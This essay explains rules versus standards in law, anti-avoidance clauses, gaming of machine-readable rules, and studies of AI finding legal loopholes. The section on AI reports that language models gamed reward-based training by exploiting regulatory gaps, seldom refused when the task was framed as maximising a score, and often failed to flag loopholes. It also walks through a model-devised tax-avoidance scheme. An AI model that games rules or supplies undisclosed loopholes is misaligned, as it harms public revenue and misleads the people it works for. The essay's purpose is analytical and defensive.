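### A tax threshold and an anti-avoidance clause

Suppose a country charges every company with sales of at least $1 million a yearly levy of $50,000. The owner of a company with sales of $1.6 million splits it into two companies that sell $800,000 each. Lawyers and extra paperwork cost him $5,000 a year, so he saves $45,000, and the business carries on as before.

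Parliament can respond with another rule that counts companies with the same owner as one. He transfers one company to his wife. Parliament adds spouses to the rule, and he uses a cousin. Each amendment also applies to people it wasn't meant for, such as a married couple with two unrelated businesses.

Many countries instead have a *general anti-avoidance clause*, a standard that lets the tax authority disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. Let $p$ be the chance that the authority challenges the split and wins, and suppose the penalty is half of the unpaid tax. The owner's expected gain is then

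$$50{,}000(1-p) - 25{,}000\,p - 5{,}000 = 45{,}000 - 75{,}000\,p$$

The split is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 60 percent. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 90 percent, so a clause that only takes back the tax is a weak deterrent. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* explains that a taxpayer in the United States who discloses a strategy may avoid penalties if the strategy has a "reasonable basis" in law, even if it would fail in court.

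The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in 1999 that standards like this can keep tax law simple. Lawmakers can normally ignore rare cases when they write a rule, because getting a few wrong does little harm. In tax, however, a rare case that the rule gets wrong in the taxpayer's favour soon becomes common, because advisers sell it to their clients. A legislature that uses only rules must therefore address every such case, while one that also has a standard can keep its simple threshold for the many companies that aren't trying to get around it. The argument applies equally to a learned rule, because old records contain few examples of arrangements that nobody yet had a reason to make.

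### Machine-made rules for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into simple commands called *microdirectives*, one for each situation. A driver might see on her dashboard that the limit on a wet stretch of road is 47 miles an hour. She would know exactly what the law required, and the limit would fit the conditions about as well as a judge's later view of a reasonable speed. In Kaplow's terms, a very detailed rule would take little effort to write or look up.

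The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat would also fit the law to the person. In their book *Personalized Law*, a novice driving through an unfamiliar city in the rain would have a lower speed limit than an experienced driver on a familiar road in sunshine. Ben-Shahar notes in the UChicago News article *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?* that such rules would save 12,000 lives a year if they cut the 40,000 annual road deaths by 30 percent. The two scholars also think uniform law is often unfair. A $100 parking fine hurts a poor driver far more than a rich one, and Finland already sets traffic fines by income.

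In their chapter *Manipulation*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) describe three ways people change their behaviour to get a more favourable rule. If courts demand more care from people with better skills, a surgeon has less reason to improve hers. People can also pretend, for example by driving gently only in the months when the state is measuring them. And they can take advantage of the rule that applies to someone else, as when a rich motorist pays a poorer friend to say that the friend was driving.

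Ben-Shahar and Porat think the problem is minor, because each trait usually has only a small effect on what the law requires of a person. Where manipulation could be serious, they would use traits that people can't manipulate.

The first reply works well when people have to change traits one at a time. If fifty traits together can move a fine by 1,000 dollars, changing one saves about 20 dollars, which is rarely worth the trouble. But one action may change many traits. A phone app that sent the state false records of a user's movements, purchases and sleep might change forty traits and save her 800 dollars. Medicare's payment formula has used dozens of groups of conditions since 2004, and insurers have still found it worthwhile to search members' records for more diagnoses.

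The second reply depends on finding enough suitable traits. Age, race and sex are all hard to fake, but the law often forbids officials to use race and sex. How somebody drives is a better guide to a safe speed limit than any of these, but drivers can change how they drive while the state is monitoring them.

Barry and colleagues describe a case where more precise law does worse than crude law. A health service gives livers to the sickest patients first. Bob, who has a bad liver, drinks a bottle of champagne to make it worse and moves up the queue. No test would expose him, because he really is sicker. If the service treated patients in the order they applied, he would have no reason to drink.

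They conclude that a perfectly personalised law works as designed only if nobody it governs can gain by changing their behaviour, a condition economists call *incentive compatibility*. They think this condition is extremely hard to meet, but still expect personalised law to be useful. They also quote earlier work in which Porat and the law professor Lior Strahilevitz accepted that strategic behaviour would be a bigger problem for binding law than for default rules, which people can opt out of.

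Another weakness of Casey and Niblett's proposal is that people could game it. Microdirectives are rules by Kaplow's definition, because the machine settles their content before anybody acts. This helps the honest driver, but it also helps the company owner, who could ask the system how it would treat a split with his wife as the second owner, then with a cousin, then with a trust, and go ahead only when he got the answer he wanted.

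### Firms that can read the exact boundary

Exact wording created gaps in laws long before anyone proposed microdirectives. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article about laws that rely on poor stand-ins for their purpose, gives the example of a 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so they didn't break the treaty. It didn't agree to a ban that covered them until 1979.

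Detailed rules don't reliably prevent avoidance. A 1992 US law set out an elaborate system of royalties on digital music recorders, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Judges later held that the law didn't cover an early MP3 player because it copied music from a computer. They acknowledged that any recorder could avoid the law in the same way.

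Some governments now want to publish law as software as well as text, an approach called *Rules as Code*, so that firms can check automatically whether they comply. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* warns that code removes the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language, and predicts that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail. Even where an attempt succeeds, firms can use the code to test how close they can get to the legal limit.

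Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated markets of 80 firms under a legal limit on risk. Each firm chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. Firms learned from their own profits and copied successful rivals. The study measured both the share of firms whose real conduct was just inside the limit and the share that appeared to be there in the regulator's data. The two can differ because a clearer rule makes the data more precise, and a regulator may then see more firms near the limit even though none has changed its conduct.

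| Law | Firms just inside the limit | As seen in the regulator's data | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, updated | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, with anti-gaming measures | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

Making the rule machine-readable increased clustering in firms' real conduct, and increased it even more in the data. In the updated version, the regulator adjusted the limit and the audit rate whenever harm or clustering rose. This reduced harm a little, but its effect on clustering in firms' real conduct was too small to distinguish from chance.

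The anti-gaming version did better without a larger audit budget. It made audits less predictable and added a check on outcomes, so that an intervention could be triggered by signs of harm as well as by signs that a firm had crossed the limit. Interventions more than doubled. Some gaming continued, and the share of firms using loopholes rose slightly, from 0.114 to 0.126.

Almost all of the reduction in harm came from the check on outcomes. In a smaller set of runs, removing the check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. The check works much like a standard, because the regulator looks at what a firm has done and what followed. Even with the check, harm was about as high under the machine-readable law as under the vague one.

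These results rest entirely on assumed behaviour. He chose the firms' costs, profits and harms instead of estimating them from a real industry, and presents the results as showing what such assumptions can produce. Some of those assumptions favour the result, because firms in the model copy profitable tricks more readily and adjust faster when rules are easier for machines to read. When only the regulator's data became more precise, the share of firms just inside the limit was 0.376, compared with 0.413 when everything changed together. The simulated firms are also unusually lawless, choosing to break the law openly about half the time under fixed machine-readable rules, even when penalties were high.

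So the simulation gives a reason to expect clustering, but a government can't use it to predict how much. A better test would compare the number of firms just inside a real threshold before and after a government publishes that threshold as code.

### What standards cost

Standards burden people who aren't avoiding anything. Suppose two sisters each own a bakery with sales of 800,000 dollars. Under the threshold alone, they know that neither owes the levy. With the anti-avoidance clause, they face perhaps a 10 percent chance each year that the authority will treat the bakeries as one business split to save tax. Back tax and a penalty would come to 75,000 dollars, so their expected cost is 7,500 dollars a year. They might respond wastefully to the standard, by paying a lawyer for an opinion or by giving up a shared delivery van to look more separate.

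Judges can also disagree. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, argues that the US Supreme Court's broad standards give lower courts so much discretion that their decisions are often inconsistent. If one court would reject the owner's split 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the owner would expect to lose 15,000 dollars in the first and gain 15,000 in the second. Identical companies could then pay different amounts of tax because they are in different districts.

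Courts are also slow. If 300 companies split in two and the first case takes five years to decide, $75 million in levies will be in doubt by the time the other companies know whether they owe anything.

Vagueness is even harder to justify in criminal law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this phrase covers sharing a password with a partner or checking social media at work against company policy. *The governance misspecification problem* recounts that courts narrowed its meaning only after prosecutors had charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules.

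Vagueness can help a state that can't afford much enforcement. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) shows that when a state stops enforcing a rule, people can tell fairly easily. A driver who sees others pass a police car at 70 mph in a 55 mph zone without being stopped learns that she can do the same. If the law only requires a reasonable speed, she can't tell whether the police have given up or just thought that 70 was reasonable, so she may keep her speed down.

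Better prediction may reduce the uncertainty. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computers make standards more attractive because people can more easily forecast how courts will apply them. Better forecasts would help the sisters, who could learn cheaply that their bakeries are safe, but they would also help the company owner. If software trained on past rulings could compare fifty ways to split his company and find one that a court would reject only 20 percent of the time, his expected gain would be 30,000 dollars.

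At that point he is treating the court's past decisions much like a published rule. Unlike a fixed threshold, the court can still look at his new arrangement and decide against it, but it gives up much of this advantage if it follows its earlier decisions very closely.

### How well AI finds loopholes

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* tested language models on 36 known US tax strategies. Each took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to reconstruct, because public sources leave out the details that would let others copy it. The models received the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and had to devise a strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully workable one in 11 of 36 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so in 7.

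One of the strategies from o1-preview appears to be new. In an example with invented numbers, a taxpayer owns 90 percent of a fund. The fund buys two investments, one of which loses 100,000 dollars when the other gains 100,000. It sells the losing investment, and 90,000 dollars of the loss goes to the taxpayer. The other members then pay in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 percent. Later in the same tax year the fund sells the winning investment, and only 10,000 dollars of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The taxpayer therefore reports a net loss of 80,000 dollars, although the fund as a whole has lost nothing. The other members report the matching gain, so the scheme saves tax overall only if they pay a lower rate.

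The models were much worse at telling good strategies from bad ones. When the researchers replaced a step in each of the 36 known strategies with one that ruined it, OpenAI's o3 called 12 of them viable and Claude 4 called 20 viable. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models are considerably stronger, so the scores probably understate what a tax adviser can now get from AI.

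A model may find loopholes even when nobody asks for them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 32 real sets of rules, leaving out the fixes that authorities had later made to address loopholes. A small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote plans in ordinary prose. A second model worked out how well each plan would do, and training reinforced the best ones. The instructions never mentioned loopholes, but the trained model's plans exploited 61 percent of the gaps that the historical fixes had closed.

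In a simulation of US drug patents, for example, the model first exploited a provision that let a manufacturer delay a cheaper rival repeatedly, by 30 months each time. In 2003, Congress limited this to a single delay. The model then used payments that keep rivals off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Finally, it found tactics such as moving patients to a slightly altered drug, which bills now before Congress would restrict.

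Training may matter less than these results suggest. Without any training, the same model found 54 percent of the historical gaps when it had as many attempts. Some of this could be memory, because the loopholes were public knowledge. Liu and colleagues also tested both models on 20 invented sets of rules in fictional worlds, where memory would be less useful. The trained model found 52 percent of the gaps and the untrained one 61 percent. This is good evidence that even small models can find loopholes, but weaker evidence that training them to earn rewards makes them better at it.

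After each success, the system added a rule to close the loophole. In five longer runs of 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many of its later plans adapted an old trick to satisfy the wording of the new rule, as the company owner did when he replaced his wife with a cousin. Another model had written the new rules, which often addressed the visible tactic but not the underlying problem. Better drafting might have stopped more of these plans.

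AI companies' safeguards are unlikely to prevent this. Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for loopholes, but they almost never refused when the task was to get the highest score. When the trained models reviewed their own plans, they recognised only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. Someone who asks how to pay as little tax as the law allows may therefore get a loophole without any warning that it is one.

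Tax authorities may also hear about new schemes later. Some countries require people to report avoidance schemes, but Michel (2026) reports in *Indicator deep dive*, a Tax Justice Network article, that such requirements are in decline just as AI creates new problems for tax transparency. Where the duty to report falls mainly on advisers, a company that finds a scheme with its own software may have no adviser to report it.

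### Searching a bill before it becomes law

Legislators can run the same search first. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) describe their plan for Shelter Check, a system that would let Congress, the courts and the US tax authority find avoidance strategies before accountants and lawyers do. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2026) compares this kind of search to software testing. Microsoft began using a program called a model checker to catch faults in device drivers before releasing them, and Shapiro thinks machines can likewise find legal loopholes before lawyers do.

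For the levy on companies, a search could work like this:

1. A model reads the bill, the related tax law and a description of a typical company, and proposes ways for the company to pay less.
2. A second model discards proposals that would break the law or save nothing.
3. Tax lawyers check the rest.
4. Drafters amend the bill, and the search starts again, because an amendment can open a new gap.

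The second step is currently a weak point. Suppose the first model proposes 1,000 schemes, of which 100 would work. If the second model passes all 100 and a third of the bad ones, as o3 did with the ruined strategies, the lawyers will receive 400 schemes, 300 of them useless. That is still less work than checking all 1,000. Liu and colleagues also insist that experts verify any loophole a model proposes before anyone acts on it.

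The search will miss some loopholes too. If a bill has 20 and the search finds 61 percent, about eight will remain. Advisers need only one, and they can keep looking for years with newer models. A general anti-avoidance clause gives the tax authority some protection against loopholes that nobody found. The authority can also repeat the search whenever a stronger model comes out.

Publishing loopholes found in a bill is safer than publishing those found in a law already in force. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors gave all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the tax authority but released only five to the public, because publishing them all could help people avoid tax. A loophole in a bill can't cost revenue until the bill passes, so legislators can discuss it openly and fix it first.

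Some loopholes are deliberate. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier compares tax advisers to hackers who read every line of a program for weaknesses, but notes that lobbyists also try to get provisions inserted for their clients. The 2017 US tax law, for instance, contained a special break for oil and gas investment partnerships. A search could find such a provision and estimate its cost, but legislators who wanted it would have no reason to remove it. If the results were public before the vote, those legislators would at least have to defend it.
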